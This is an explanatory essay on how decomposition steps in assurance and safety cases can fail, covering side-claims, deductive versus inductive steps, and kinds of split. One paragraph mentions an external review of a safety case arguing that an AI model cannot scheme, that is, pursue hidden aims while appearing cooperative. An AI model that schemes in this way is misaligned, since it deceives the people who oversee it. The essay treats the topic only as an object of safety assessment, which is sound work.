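# Decomposition steps in assurance arguments: when subclaims do and do not establish the whole claim

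## Assurance cases and the decomposition step

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as security or reliability, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", in the words of the defence standard quoted in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Most assurance cases rely heavily on decomposition. Someone who cannot show in one step that a whole system is safe instead shows something about each of its components, each hazard it faces or each phase of its life. But the claims about the parts can all be true while the claim about the whole is false.

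Regulators came to ask for assurance cases partly because early safety codes were based on past accidents. Investigators found a cause, and the next edition of the code explained how to avoid it. This works well for buildings but less well for anything new. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aeroplanes, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit account of why meeting them is enough (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). An assurance case has to contain that account. In the offshore industry, the public inquiry into the explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform concluded that operators should present their safety assessments as a safety case and keep it up to date (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024, *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*). The practice has since spread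 to nuclear power, railways, cars, medical devices and defence, all of which appear in the survey of standards in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). In Australia, nobody may build, run or decommission an offshore petroleum facility without a safety case in force for that stage.

The developers of a system, its assurance case, or both need to satisfy themselves that the system is safe, which means going through everything. Evaluators and certifiers then decide whether to allow its deployment. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) expect evaluators to understand why the system has the claimed property, investigate the areas that interest them, and finish with a written decision, called a "sentencing statement". They do not expect evaluators to rebuild the case or check every detail. This matters for decomposition because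 a list of well-supported subclaims does not show an evaluator that another subclaim is missing.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The plainest notation for assurance cases is in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from Adelard, the London safety firm that developed it. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". An argument explains how other claims, or evidence, support that claim. Adelard's example is "argue by considering safety of subsystems", which needs further support, as discussed later. Evidence is a reference to something outside the argument, such as a hardware reliability report or the design documents for an interlock. Bloomfield and Rushby call test results merely data, not evidence, until someone ties them to a claim. A diagram of the case looks like a tree, with the overall claim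 at the top and evidence at the bottom, though one subclaim may support several others.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, is the other common way to draw the same tree. In GSN, claims are "goals", arguments are "strategies" and references to evidence are "solutions". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current definition, and it warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

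The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 defines vocabulary for assurance cases without prescribing a notation. Its second part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an inference as a step of reasoning, in a stated context, from one or more claims (the premises) to a further claim (the conclusion). An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The standard includes soundness in its definition of an assurance case but places no requirements on the quality of a case's contents, so a team can follow it and still write a bad inference. Its list of places where uncertainty enters a case begins with the validity of the inference between a claim and the claims supporting it.

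Left to themselves, people write argument steps in all sorts of ways. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived from them a small set of reusable steps. CAE has five of these building blocks:

- Decomposition splits a claim, or the thing it is about, into several pieces and makes a subclaim about each.
- Substitution carries a claim across from one thing to another that is near enough equivalent, for instance from a model of a system to the system itself.
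- Concretion swaps a vague claim for a precise one, so that "safe" becomes a figure for the probability of some kind of loss.
- Calculation works out the truth or value of a claim from other claims, as when average retrieval time follows from the speeds of a cache and a main memory and the chance of finding the data in the cache.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim at the bottom of the tree directly to the evidence for it.

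In the typical case that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, concretion comes near the top, substitutions then lead from abstract descriptions of the system to its implementation, and each branch ends in evidence. Decomposition can occur at any level. Substitution and concretion each rest on a single main subclaim, but decomposition rests on a list of subclaims that may be incomplete.

### One step, drawn out

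Rushby uses an example, adapted from the GSN standard, of a small control system with three known hazards, H1, H2 and H3. In one step of the example, the parent claim is roughly that the control system is acceptably safe to operate. It has roughly three subclaims: that the developers have eliminated H1, that the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year, and that the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. The side-claim is that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards and that the worst outcomes of H2 and H3 are no more severe than the analysts assessed them to be. (Rushby's 2015 text has "side-warrant", a term that goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin.) The justification is a prose explanation of why the subclaims, given the side-claim, establish the parent claim: the system is safe because the developers have eliminated or adequately reduced every hazard to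 its safe operation.

The side-claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false, and it needs its own support. For a split over hazards, that support might be evidence that the analysts used a well-accepted method and applied it diligently. The justification, by contrast, explains the reasoning. McGeorge and Glomsrud even say that without a stated justification, the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined".

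The condition for the step to be sound can now be put plainly: if every subclaim is true and the side-claim is true, then the parent claim has to be true as well. Write C for the parent claim, C₁ to Cₙ for the subclaims and W for the side-claim, and it becomes

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ∧ W → C

where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". Bloomfield and Rushby start from a slightly different form, W → (C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ → C), in which the side-claim acts as a licence for the step: grant W, and the subclaims deliver the parent. The two forms are logically equivalent. Whatever its special status in the diagram, then, the side-claim is one more premise, and a false side-claim undoes the step just as a false subclaim would.

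The subclaims imply the whole claim, but the whole claim can be true even if a subclaim is false. If the evidence for the figure on H2 turns out to be worthless, the case no longer shows that the control system is safe, though this does not mean the system is dangerous.

There is a wrinkle in the arrow, too. In elementary logic an implication counts as true whenever its conclusion is true, whatever stands in front of it. If the control system happens to be safe, then "the casing is grey → the system is safe" is true in that thin sense, and it is no use to anybody. What a case needs is the stronger relation in the ISO definition, where the parent claim *cannot* be false while the subclaims and the side-claim are all true. It also needs a reason for believing this that does not depend on already knowing the system to be safe, and supplying that reason is the justification's job. (Engineers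 disagree about whether every step must meet so strict a standard, or whether strong support will sometimes do.)

The control-system step does not quite meet this standard as written. Neither the subclaims nor the side-claim specifies how often a hazard of a given severity may occur before the system stops being "acceptably safe". In the original GSN diagram, that information is in a separate context node, which refers the reader to a document of tolerability targets. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want the side-claim to cover hazards in combination, and this one does not cover H2 and H3 occurring together. Neither gap looks hard to fill, but noticing them takes close reading, even in a textbook example with three subclaims.

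Software tools give limited help here. A diagram editor can ensure that the claim one step delivers is exactly the claim the next step uses, which is all that Bloomfield and Rushby mean by "logical validity". Whether the subclaims imply the parent claim depends on what the words mean, so they rely on human judgment for that. The terminology can be confusing because a step with a gap makes an argument invalid in the ISO vocabulary but unsound in theirs. They treat each step as an axiom, so a bad step is a false axiom.

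Both notations also let an author omit the element between a claim and its subclaims. Adelard treats the argument element as optional, and in GSN a goal may connect to its subgoals with no strategy in between. Rushby dislikes this because different readers may supply different reasons why the subgoals suffice. In the GSN control-system diagram, for example, the top goal connects directly to two subgoals. One is that the identified hazards are under control, and the other is that the software went through a development process of suitable rigour. Rushby could only guess how the claim about hazards and the claim about process fit together. The software might have been a source of hazards or a safeguard against them, and the two readings call for different assurance cases.

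### Two ways for the step to fail

A decomposition can fail even when every one of its subclaims is true, and it does so in two basic ways.

A decomposition can fail because its list is incomplete. Suppose the control system has a fourth hazard, H4, that nobody thought of. All three subclaims are still true and backed by excellent evidence, but the system may still hurt someone. If the author wrote down the side-claim that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards, that side-claim is false. If the author left it out, the subclaims do not imply the parent claim. The argument has the same gap in both cases, but writing down the side-claim gives a reviewer a specific statement to challenge.

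An everyday example comes from a tutorial by Michael Holloway, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. A teenager called Jon wants a lift to a game from his friend Tim, and Jon's father would like to see a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four subclaims: Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving, has not been in an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby find these reasonable, but ask whether they are the most important topics and whether they are sufficient. A boy who passed his test last month and has driven carefully to school a few times since could satisfy all four and still be a risky driver on a wet road at night, because none of them covers experience. Bloomfield and Rushby would have people who study young men's driving decide which subclaims the case needs,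 since neither Jon nor his father is likely to know.

The other failure can occur even when no members are missing. Rushby's example is an aeroplane. Showing that its wheels, rudder, wings and every other part, including each rivet, are safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. If a mechanic connects sound pedals to a sound rudder the wrong way round, the aeroplane will turn left when the pilot wants to go right. An aeroplane's safety depends on how its parts fit together and interact, so it does not follow from the safety of each part.

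Some properties do carry over from the parts to the whole. Rushby contrasts the aeroplane with a claim that a software system will generate no runtime exceptions (errors that arise while a program is running), which one might well support by showing that each software component generates none. An exception has to arise somewhere in the code, so if the list of components covers all the code, and no component generates an exception whatever input reaches it, the system won't generate one either. This argument has the same form as the one about the aeroplane. Rushby says that whether the form works depends on the property, the nature of the system, and how the subsystems make it up.

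Adelard's sample argument, "argue by considering safety of subsystems", needs a side-claim stating that the property of the whole follows from the same property of the parts, joined as they are. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists this as typical content for a side-claim, along with the requirement that the subclaims together cover the parent claim. An engineer could write and defend such a side-claim for the runtime exceptions, but for the aeroplane it would read "an aeroplane is safe whenever each of its parts is safe", which few engineers would endorse.

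## The side-claim and the demand for entailment

In a decomposition, the side-claim is usually that the list is complete and that the property carries over from its members to the whole. Sometimes it is just a numerical limit. In Rushby's example, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. If they run one after another, they take at most 9 milliseconds in total, so the mechanism connecting them may take at most 1 millisecond. The side-claim must include this limit because none of the three subclaims covers it.

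A step can be written as W → (S → C) or as S ∧ W → C, where W is the side-claim, S is all the subclaims together, and C is the parent claim. The two formulas are equivalent because they are false in exactly the same case. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So W → (S → C) is false only when W is true and S → C is false, which means W and S are true and C is false. S ∧ W → C is also false only in that case.

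One reason to draw the side-claim in its own box is that it needs a different sort of support from the subclaims. "The developers have eliminated H1" is a claim about the control system, and the evidence for it might be a design document or a proof. The claim that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards is also about the system, but the evidence for it is mostly about who looked for hazards, by what method and how carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe the side-claim as a way to "factor" out the reasons for thinking a step deductive, so that these get proper attention and the main argument stays simple. A team can then give the side-claim its own argument or declare it as an assumption.

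The other reason is reading order. A subclaim such as y/x > 3 has no meaning if x is zero, so a reader needs to know that x ≠ 0 before reading it. Rushby considers interpreting each subclaim on the assumption that all the others are true, but this can make the reasoning circular (A holds given B, and B holds given A). The compromise is to read from left to right, assuming only what came before. Any subclaim can then act as an assumption if it comes early enough, so the side-claim still has no special logical status.

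### Toulmin's warrant

The idea of a separate licence for an argument step comes from Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought formal logic favoured one kind of reasoning and neglected others that matter more in daily life. In one of his examples, Peterson is a Swede, and scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. In Toulmin's terms, Peterson's being a Swede is the grounds, the generalisation about Swedes is the warrant that connects the grounds to the claim, and "almost certainly" is the qualifier. Figures on church membership would be backing for the warrant. The argument can also have a rebuttal, a circumstance in which it would fail, such as Peterson being a priest in Rome.

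The people who first developed safety cases knew that nobody can list everything that might affect a system's safety, so a theory of less-than-certain argument suited them. They kept the claim, the grounds and the warrant more or less intact but dropped the qualifier, so a reader often cannot tell whether a step is meant to prove its claim or only to make it likely. Rushby would like authors to restore the qualifier in any case that is not fully deductive.

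The older name "side-warrant" is a little misleading, because Toulmin's warrant corresponds to the justification, while the side-claim is closer to a negated rebuttal. In the control-system step, for example, "there is a fourth hazard" would be a rebuttal, and the side-claim is "there are no other hazards".

Rushby regards Toulmin's influence on the field as unfortunate. In logic, people can check whether a conclusion follows without settling whether the premises are true, and anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion. Toulmin gave up this separation with subjects like ethics and aesthetics in mind, where the parties may not share any premises. Engineers' doubts about a flight-control system are doubts about the world, and Rushby sees no reason why these should call for a new kind of logic. Bloomfield and Rushby now use a device descended from Toulmin's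 to turn a plausible step into a deductive one, which is nearly the opposite of Toulmin's purpose.

### An example from aviation software

Software for a commercial aeroplane starts from system requirements, which state what a function must do for the aeroplane to be safe. Developers turn these into high-level requirements, the top layer of the software's own specification. Section 6.3.1 of DO-178C lists seven objectives for reviewing that layer. The high-level requirements should comply with the system requirements, be traceable to them, be accurate and consistent, be verifiable, conform to standards and suit the target computer, and the algorithms should be accurate. The guideline contains no argument for choosing these seven, so Rushby reconstructed one.

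The parent claim is that the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements. Rushby takes this to mean that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the high-level requirements, and that the high-level requirements contain no function that the system requirements do not call for. "Comply with" seems to cover the first half and "are traceable to" the second, which gives the step

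comply ∧ traceable → correctly represent

Rushby at first labels this step inductive because it is not yet clear that the two subclaims are enough. The caution is justified, because the text of the traceability objective describes checking that the system requirements "were developed into" the high-level ones, which means tracing forward from each system requirement. The objective's title suggests tracing each high-level requirement back to a system requirement, which would expose any extras. Suppose the system requirements call for an alarm when cabin pressure drops, and the high-level requirements specify the alarm and also a button that silences it. A reviewer tracing forward from the alarm would find nothing wrong, and would have to trace back from the button to discover that no system requirement calls for it.

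Rushby does not write out a side-claim for this step, but it would therefore have to state that the tracing starts from the high-level requirements and covers all of them. Even then, the tracing could go wrong. Rushby points out that a reviewer might trace every explicit condition back to its source and still miss an action specified in an "else" clause, which some specification languages provide for cases where none of the listed conditions applies.

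Then comes a deliberately flawed variant. Rushby replaces traceability with accurate algorithms as the second subclaim, and demotes traceability to a "confidence item". A confidence item is something that makes people more comfortable with a step if it is true, but does not undo the step if it is false. The logical part of the variant is

comply ∧ accurate algorithms → correctly represent

The silencing button is a counterexample to this step. The high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and the algorithm behind the button may be flawless, but the specification still contains a function that nobody wanted. Traceability would rule this out. But traceability is only a confidence item here, so the step is supposed to hold even when traceability is false, and those are the cases in which the step fails. Adding more confidence items cannot help, because each is optional in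 the same way, but making traceability a subclaim again repairs the step.

Rushby suggests two places for the five objectives that neither half of the claim needs, and has no strong preference between them. They could support a third subclaim, that the high-level requirements are fit for purpose. Or they could move down to the evidence. A reviewer's finding that the high-level requirements comply means little if those requirements contradict each other, so checking their consistency makes the finding more credible.

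The objective of compatibility with the target computer fits least well. In the 1990s Rushby worked on a change to the Space Shuttle's flight software whose system requirements specified a triply nested loop. Many months into the work, it became clear that the Shuttle's old computers could not run such a loop in the few milliseconds available. High-level requirements that correctly represented those system requirements would have included the loop too. Compatibility was plainly important to the project, but it bears on a different claim from whether the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements.

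### Where the doubt should go

Everyone in this dispute accepts that an assurance case cannot prove a system safe. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, accepts that the steps from evidence to a claim are always inductive, and hence that the case as a whole is inductive. The disagreement is about interior steps, which go from subclaims to a parent claim. Rushby wants all of these to be deductive, so that all the uncertainty is in the evidence. Each piece of evidence for a claim adds some weight, and people have formal and informal methods for judging when the total is enough. Subclaims do not accumulate like that, because the step needs every one of them.

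One argument for requiring entailment is practical. Nobody can keep all of a large case in mind, so reviewers have to assess it one step at a time. They can check a deductive step on its own by asking whether the parent claim could be false while everything directly below it is true. An author who labels a step inductive admits that it has a gap. Rushby reasons that if the gap is negligible, the author could have called the step deductive, and if something elsewhere in the case makes up for the gap, reviewers can't judge the step on its own.

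Rushby also argues that nobody can tell how big such a gap is. Any respectable inductive step must be nearly deductive, in the sense that some missing premise *a* would complete it:

*a* ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ → C

If no such premise is imaginable, the step is a fallacy. If the author knows anything about *a*, leaving it out would be irresponsible. So the author must know nothing about *a*, and cannot estimate how much doubt it introduces. In Rushby's view, confidence items do not help, because no one can determine when a step has enough of them, and authors are tempted to keep adding more.

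This seems too strong. A safety engineer may have no idea which hazard a team has missed and still have a fair idea of how often similar teams miss one. That frequency bears on whether the list of hazards is complete, so it naturally counts as evidence about the side-claim, which is more or less where Rushby wants to put the doubt.

Rushby describes the recommendation as "radical", since people in the field generally regard assurance cases as entirely inductive arguments. The obvious objection is that deductive steps are very hard to write. Rushby replies that assurance really is hard and that inductive steps only hide the difficulty. Authors can also choose most of their subclaims, much as a mathematician chooses lemmas to make a proof manageable. A critic might answer that subclaims strong enough to imply the parent claim may have poor evidence behind them, and that weaker subclaims with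 good evidence would be preferable. Rushby accepts neither poorly supported subclaims nor ones too weak to imply the parent claim, and holds that if no better argument is available for the system as designed, the developers should change the design. That would be difficult for a team with a nearly finished product. Rushby suspects that deductive steps will be easier to write in arguments that software is correct than in arguments that a whole system is safe, and says that experiments are needed to find out.

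Regulators make the demand for entailment harder to meet by requiring less assurance for less critical systems. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels. If the argument behind the full set is sound, it is hard to see how an argument missing 45 of those objectives can also be sound. Rushby would restructure the argument, or keep the subclaims and accept weaker evidence for them, rather than simply delete subclaims. One could object that accepting weak evidence for a strong claim is no different from having strong evidence for a weak claim and then making an inductive step to the strong one. Rushby gives the pragmatic answer that there is a rigorous procedure for evaluating deductive steps but none for inductive ones.

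A deeper objection comes from the philosophy of science. A metal bar's length changes in proportion to the change in its temperature, unless something unyielding encases part of the bar, or someone is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that such "provisos" raise a real problem for how people understand and test scientific laws, though others, including John Earman, rejected this. A side-claim about hazards is open-ended in the same way, so it may seem more honest to call every step inductive. Rushby concedes that claiming to have found all the provisos that matter is, philosophically, hubris. But if an author writes "this claim holds under these provisos, but there may be others", a reviewer has nothing to do, whereas if the author states flatly that these are the ones that matter, a reviewer can try to prove the author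 wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since relaxed the demand slightly. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the paper that set out their current method, they ask for steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They call this style of reasoning Natural Language Deductivism. The argument has the shape of a proof, but its premises, and therefore its conclusion, are only "reasonable or plausible". The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the phrase as a criticism, arguing that informal arguments do not really work like this. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they adopt the label "with pride", because they are writing about assurance cases and not about arguments in general.

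### What formal validity adds

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon reviewed twenty papers that proposed formalizing assurance arguments. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none had substantial evidence for this. Graydon credits only Rushby with admitting that the benefit is a hypothesis. Formalization also has drawbacks, because an assurance case has to inform managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, many of whom never learned to read symbolic logic.

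A valid argument can also be plainly wrong. In Graydon's example, a computer program is given the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and it proves that Desert Bank is next to a river. The program cannot detect that "bank" has a different meaning in each premise.

The best data in this exchange come from William Greenwell and three colleagues, who examined three safety arguments and found 45 instances of seven kinds of fallacy. The most common were reasons that did not fit the claim (16) and ambiguous language (10). In four instances the arguer generalized from some members of a set to all of them, and in two the arguer inferred that the whole had a property because its parts did. Graydon notes that none of the seven kinds is strictly formal, meaning that nobody could detect it from the argument's form alone. A theorem prover cannot determine whether a list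 matches the real world or how real components interact.

Rushby uses the same study to argue the opposite, that authors obliged to write deductive steps would have made fewer of these mistakes and reviewers would have caught more of them. The two positions are closer than they look, because Graydon's complaints about readers and theorem provers are mostly about translating arguments into symbols. Graydon also observes that an argument in ordinary English can be deductive, and Bloomfield and Rushby require only that a step be deductive. An author who generalises from some members of a set to all of them would have to write down a side-claim such as "whatever holds for these members holds for the rest", and most reviewers would want to know why. The study by Greenwell and colleagues could not settle whether people catch more errors this way, since none of its three arguments was written to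 be deductive. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of argument patterns, still listed as unclear whether, and by how much, formalism can increase confidence in an argument.

### "These subclaims suffice"

One of Graydon's objections applies even to arguments in plain English. A typical safety argument says that the team identified hazards adequately and that all the identified hazards are under control, and concludes that all hazards are under control. An accident involving an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion without refuting either premise, so the step is inductive. The argument's author can make it deductive by changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified", but Graydon writes that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". The team would still have to infer from its careful search that it had found every hazard.

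Adding a side-claim can make any argument deductively valid. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends building deductive steps from just two rules. Conjunction introduction goes from A and B separately to "A and B", and modus ponens goes from A and "if A then B" to B. If the side-claim is "if these subclaims are true, the parent claim is true", the step is valid by modus ponens, whatever the subclaims are. Even "The casing is grey; if the casing is grey, the system is safe; so the system is safe" is valid, so a side-claim that does only this adds nothing to the argument.

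Unlike "these subclaims suffice", the side-claim "H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards" is specific. A reviewer can try to refute it by finding a fourth hazard, without first deciding whether the system is safe. A team can also support it with evidence of a diligent hazard analysis, whereas to support "these subclaims suffice" they would have to supply the entire missing argument.

A specific side-claim can take a lot of work to support, as an example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows. The parent claim is that a process for testing software is sound. The subclaims are that the test oracle (whatever decides whether a test result is correct) is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software under test is the actual software. The side-claim is that only a failure of one of these three conditions could make the process unsound, and Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence for it akin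 to a hazard analysis. They recommend that specialists develop a separate theory of sound testing for the case to cite, and remark that such a theory would probably supply several more subclaims. The side-claim is therefore probably false as it stands, but because it is specific, it is easy to see what would correct it.

Graydon is right that the induction has moved. It was between the premises and the conclusion, and it is now between a record of the hazard analysis and the claim that the analysis found every hazard. The total amount of doubt is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby intend this move, because the doubt now concerns a definite statement, with evidence that somebody can weigh.

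They do allow an empty side-claim while a case is under construction. In 2020 they suggested that software tools could give each inductive step a "nugatory 'something missing here' side claim". This makes the step formally deductive, but the side-claim has no evidence behind it, so it is a constant reminder that the step is imperfect. Bloomfield and Rushby later described an unsupported subclaim marked "possibly missing" that serves the same purpose. Every branch of a finished case has to end in evidence, so these placeholders should be gone by then. However, an author may mark an unsupported claim as an assumption, and the branch then counts as complete. The logic allows someone to declare "these subclaims suffice" as an assumption and call the case finished, so a human reviewer has to reject that assumption.

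In practice, authors may omit the side-claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The reviewers found many departures from CAE, including missing side-claims, poorly defined terms and an incomplete top claim. To check the logic, two of the reviewers took separate branches of the argument, considered every element, and then criticised each other's work.

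## Ways of splitting a claim and what each one assumes

Anyone decomposing a claim has to choose what to divide. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) describes a study that found only a limited number of ways of splitting claims in real safety cases from several industries. Adelard then formalised these and used a theorem prover to check that each is sound, given the right side-claim. The aim was to let an engineer pick a sound split and work through a checklist for its side-claim.

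Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, write the side-claim of a decomposition as a formula:

(X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) ∧ (P(X₁) ∧ P(X₂) ∧ … ∧ P(Xₙ) ⇒ P(X))

Here X is the thing that the author divides and P is the property. The two halves of the formula are the familiar conditions that the list is complete and that the property carries over. The second half only restates "these subclaims suffice" in symbols, so the author has to replace it with a reason that fits the particular split. How hard that is depends on what the author divides. In the fuller version of this notation, a claim has the form P(X, C, E), meaning that system X has property P in configuration C and environment E. An author can divide the property, the system, the configuration, the environment, or the time over which the claim is supposed to hold.

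Rushby's paraphrase of Adelard's list contains eight ways to split a claim, and Rushby adds a ninth, splitting over hazards. Rushby was surprised that the list omitted it, because it is one of the most common ways to structure a safety case. Adelard may have counted hazards as part of the environment. The table applies all nine to an automatic level crossing, where a controller lowers barriers across a road when a detector registers an approaching train.

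| Split, and what it divides | Specimen side-claim | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Component: the system's parts | The crossing consists of the detector, controller, lights and barriers, and is safe whenever each of them is | How the parts fit together |
| Architecture: the parts and the design that joins them | The design confines a fault to the part where it starts, and adds no hazards of its own | Hazards that the design creates |
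| Function: what the system does | The crossing only detects trains, warns drivers and moves barriers, and none of these disturbs another | Side effects |
| Attribute: the property | A crossing that is accurate, timely and reliable is safe | An attribute that nobody listed |
| Environment: the surroundings | Conditions at the site are always daylight, darkness, fog or snow | Conditions that fit no category, such as a low sun behind the lights |
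| Mode: the system's behaviour | The barriers are always up, falling, down or rising | Switches between modes |
| Configuration: the ways of setting the system up | Every crossing is the single-track or the double-track version | Set-ups that nobody planned |
| Hazard: the ways of causing harm | The only hazards are a train arriving with the barriers up and a barrier hitting a vehicle | Missing hazards, and combinations |
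| Phase: time | The listed steps are the only ways in which the state of the crossing can change | Changes between or outside the phases |

### Dividing the system

Component splits tend to fail where the components connect. Every part of the level crossing might work perfectly, but if the detector is too close to the road, a fast train will arrive before the barriers are down. An architecture split deals with this by adding subclaims about the design that connects the parts. In Rushby's example, engineers show that the architecture keeps components in separate partitions, so a fault in one cannot spread to the others. They can then argue about each component on the assumption that the others will not interfere with it.

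In *Safety Justification Frameworks*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work through an architecture split for a much simplified control system of the kind that nuclear plants use. Its software consists of an operating system and an application that calculates the control functions. In a fixed, repeating cycle, the operating system reads the inputs into set places in memory, starts the application and waits for it to finish, copies the results to the outputs, handles any operator requests, and tests itself.

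The parent claim, that the software correctly implements the required functions, is split into eight subclaims, although the software has only two components. One subclaim is about the application, and another is that the executable code matches the source code the engineers analysed. The other six are about the operating system, and two of these concern side effects. Handling the operator's requests and running the self-tests must not disrupt anything else the case relies on. If a self-test overwrote one of the set places in memory, the application would calculate correctly but use the wrong number.

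The eight subclaims would not be enough for a real system, because the example deliberately leaves out timing. The application can affect the operating system only through the time it takes to run, but running too long could disrupt the whole cycle. A full case would need a subclaim that rules this out.

The same paper warns that an architecture can create hazards. Designers add spare components, voting between them and self-tests to improve reliability, but these additions can go wrong too. A second detector at the crossing guards against failure of the first, but the designers then have to decide what happens when the two disagree. If the barriers stay down, drivers may lose patience and steer round them. The case therefore needs a further subclaim that someone has looked for such hazards and dealt with them.

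A functional split divides what the system does. The list of functions usually comes from the requirements, so it is likely to omit anything the system does that nobody asked for. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra point out in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that an off-the-shelf component can interfere with any other component on the same processor, even if its function doesn't directly affect safety. For example, a program that only logs passing trains could fill the memory that the barrier controller needs. To check for this, Adelard's engineers look for data and resources that components share, then analyse each potential interference path in detail.

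### Dividing the property

In an attribute split, the author divides the claim about the system but not the system itself. Rushby's example is security, which authors often split into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Roughly, these mean that people see only the information they are entitled to see, nobody changes it without authority, and it is there when people need it. If "secure" means all three, the parent claim is the subclaims joined by "and", so it must be true if they are all true.

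But the step is then only as good as the definition. Suppose a customer tells a bank to make a payment and later denies it, and the bank cannot prove otherwise. No data has leaked, no record has been altered and the service has stayed up, yet many people would call this a failure of security. The author could add a fourth attribute, that people cannot deny what they did, but the list might still be incomplete. Or the author could keep the three-part definition. The decomposition is then valid, but it is doubtful whether the defining step, which CAE calls a concretion, captures what the bank wants to protect.

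*The future of goal-based assurance cases* has a checklist of eleven attributes: correctness, timeliness, accuracy, reliability, availability, robustness, fail safety, usability, security, maintainability and modifiability. Bishop and colleagues consider each of them "to ensure completeness", though which ones matter for safety depends on the application. For a system that only gives advice, timeliness might not matter, while accuracy could. The checklist is a good prompt, but "ensure" is too strong, since nothing about the list shows that it is complete. An author may also consider too narrow a range of harms. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks that considers only monetary harms.

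Securing one attribute can also harm another. A website that locks an account after three wrong passwords protects confidentiality, but anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out. Extra copies of a database improve availability but give thieves more places to steal from.

The step is still valid despite conflicts like these, because a finished system that meets the confidentiality and availability subclaims has both attributes. But the conflicts threaten the evidence, because the availability team may have finished its tests before the confidentiality team added the lockout. A careful side-claim would therefore require all the subclaims to be about the same version of the system in the same conditions. Reviewers should also ask how each measure that protects one attribute affects the others.

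### Dividing the circumstances

Splits over environments, modes and configurations have a simpler side-claim, which is that the list covers every case. The author does not have to argue that the property carries over, because "safe in every mode" means safe in each one. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) formalizes this step as domain decomposition and proves that it is valid. To show that everything in a set has some property, an author divides the set into subsets and shows that everything in each subset has the property. Every member of the set must be in at least one subset.

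Bloomfield and Rushby also want the side-claim to ensure that the cases do not overlap. Overlap seems harmless for a yes-or-no claim, since it only means proving some things twice. It matters more when someone adds probabilities across the cases, because the sum counts the overlap twice.

Rushby's example of an environment split is an aircraft system that engineers show to be safe on the ground, in the air, and in transition between the two. Elsewhere Rushby calls these three "modes". Separating the terms is useful because the environment is where the aircraft is, the mode is what its software is doing, and the two may not match. Suppose the software allows full braking only in ground mode, and switches to ground mode when sensors register weight on both main wheels. An aeroplane that touches down gently on one wheel is on the ground but still in air mode. If the case has one subclaim about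 being on the ground in ground mode and another about being in the air in air mode, it misses this landing, because it covers only two of the four combinations of environment and mode.

The side-claim for Rushby's split is that there are no other modes. An author can guarantee this by making the last item "anything else", but then has to show that the system is safe in every mode that item covers, which is no easier. "Transition" is a little like such a catch-all. It covers takeoff and landing, which are very different, as well as abandoned takeoffs and landings that turn back into takeoffs. If a flight has five modes (takeoff, climb, cruise, descent and landing), there are 5 × 4 = 20 switches from one mode to another. Most should never happen, but someone has to check that they can't, or that they would do no harm.

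The level crossing has a similar problem. The barriers begin to rise after a train has passed, but if a second train is coming, they have to fall again before they are fully up. Engineers who tested the modes only in their usual order (up, falling, down, rising) would not have tested the change from rising to falling. A subclaim about one mode may also depend on how the previous mode ended. For example, the argument that an aeroplane is safe in cruise may assume that its flaps are in, which is true only if the crew or the software retracted them earlier.

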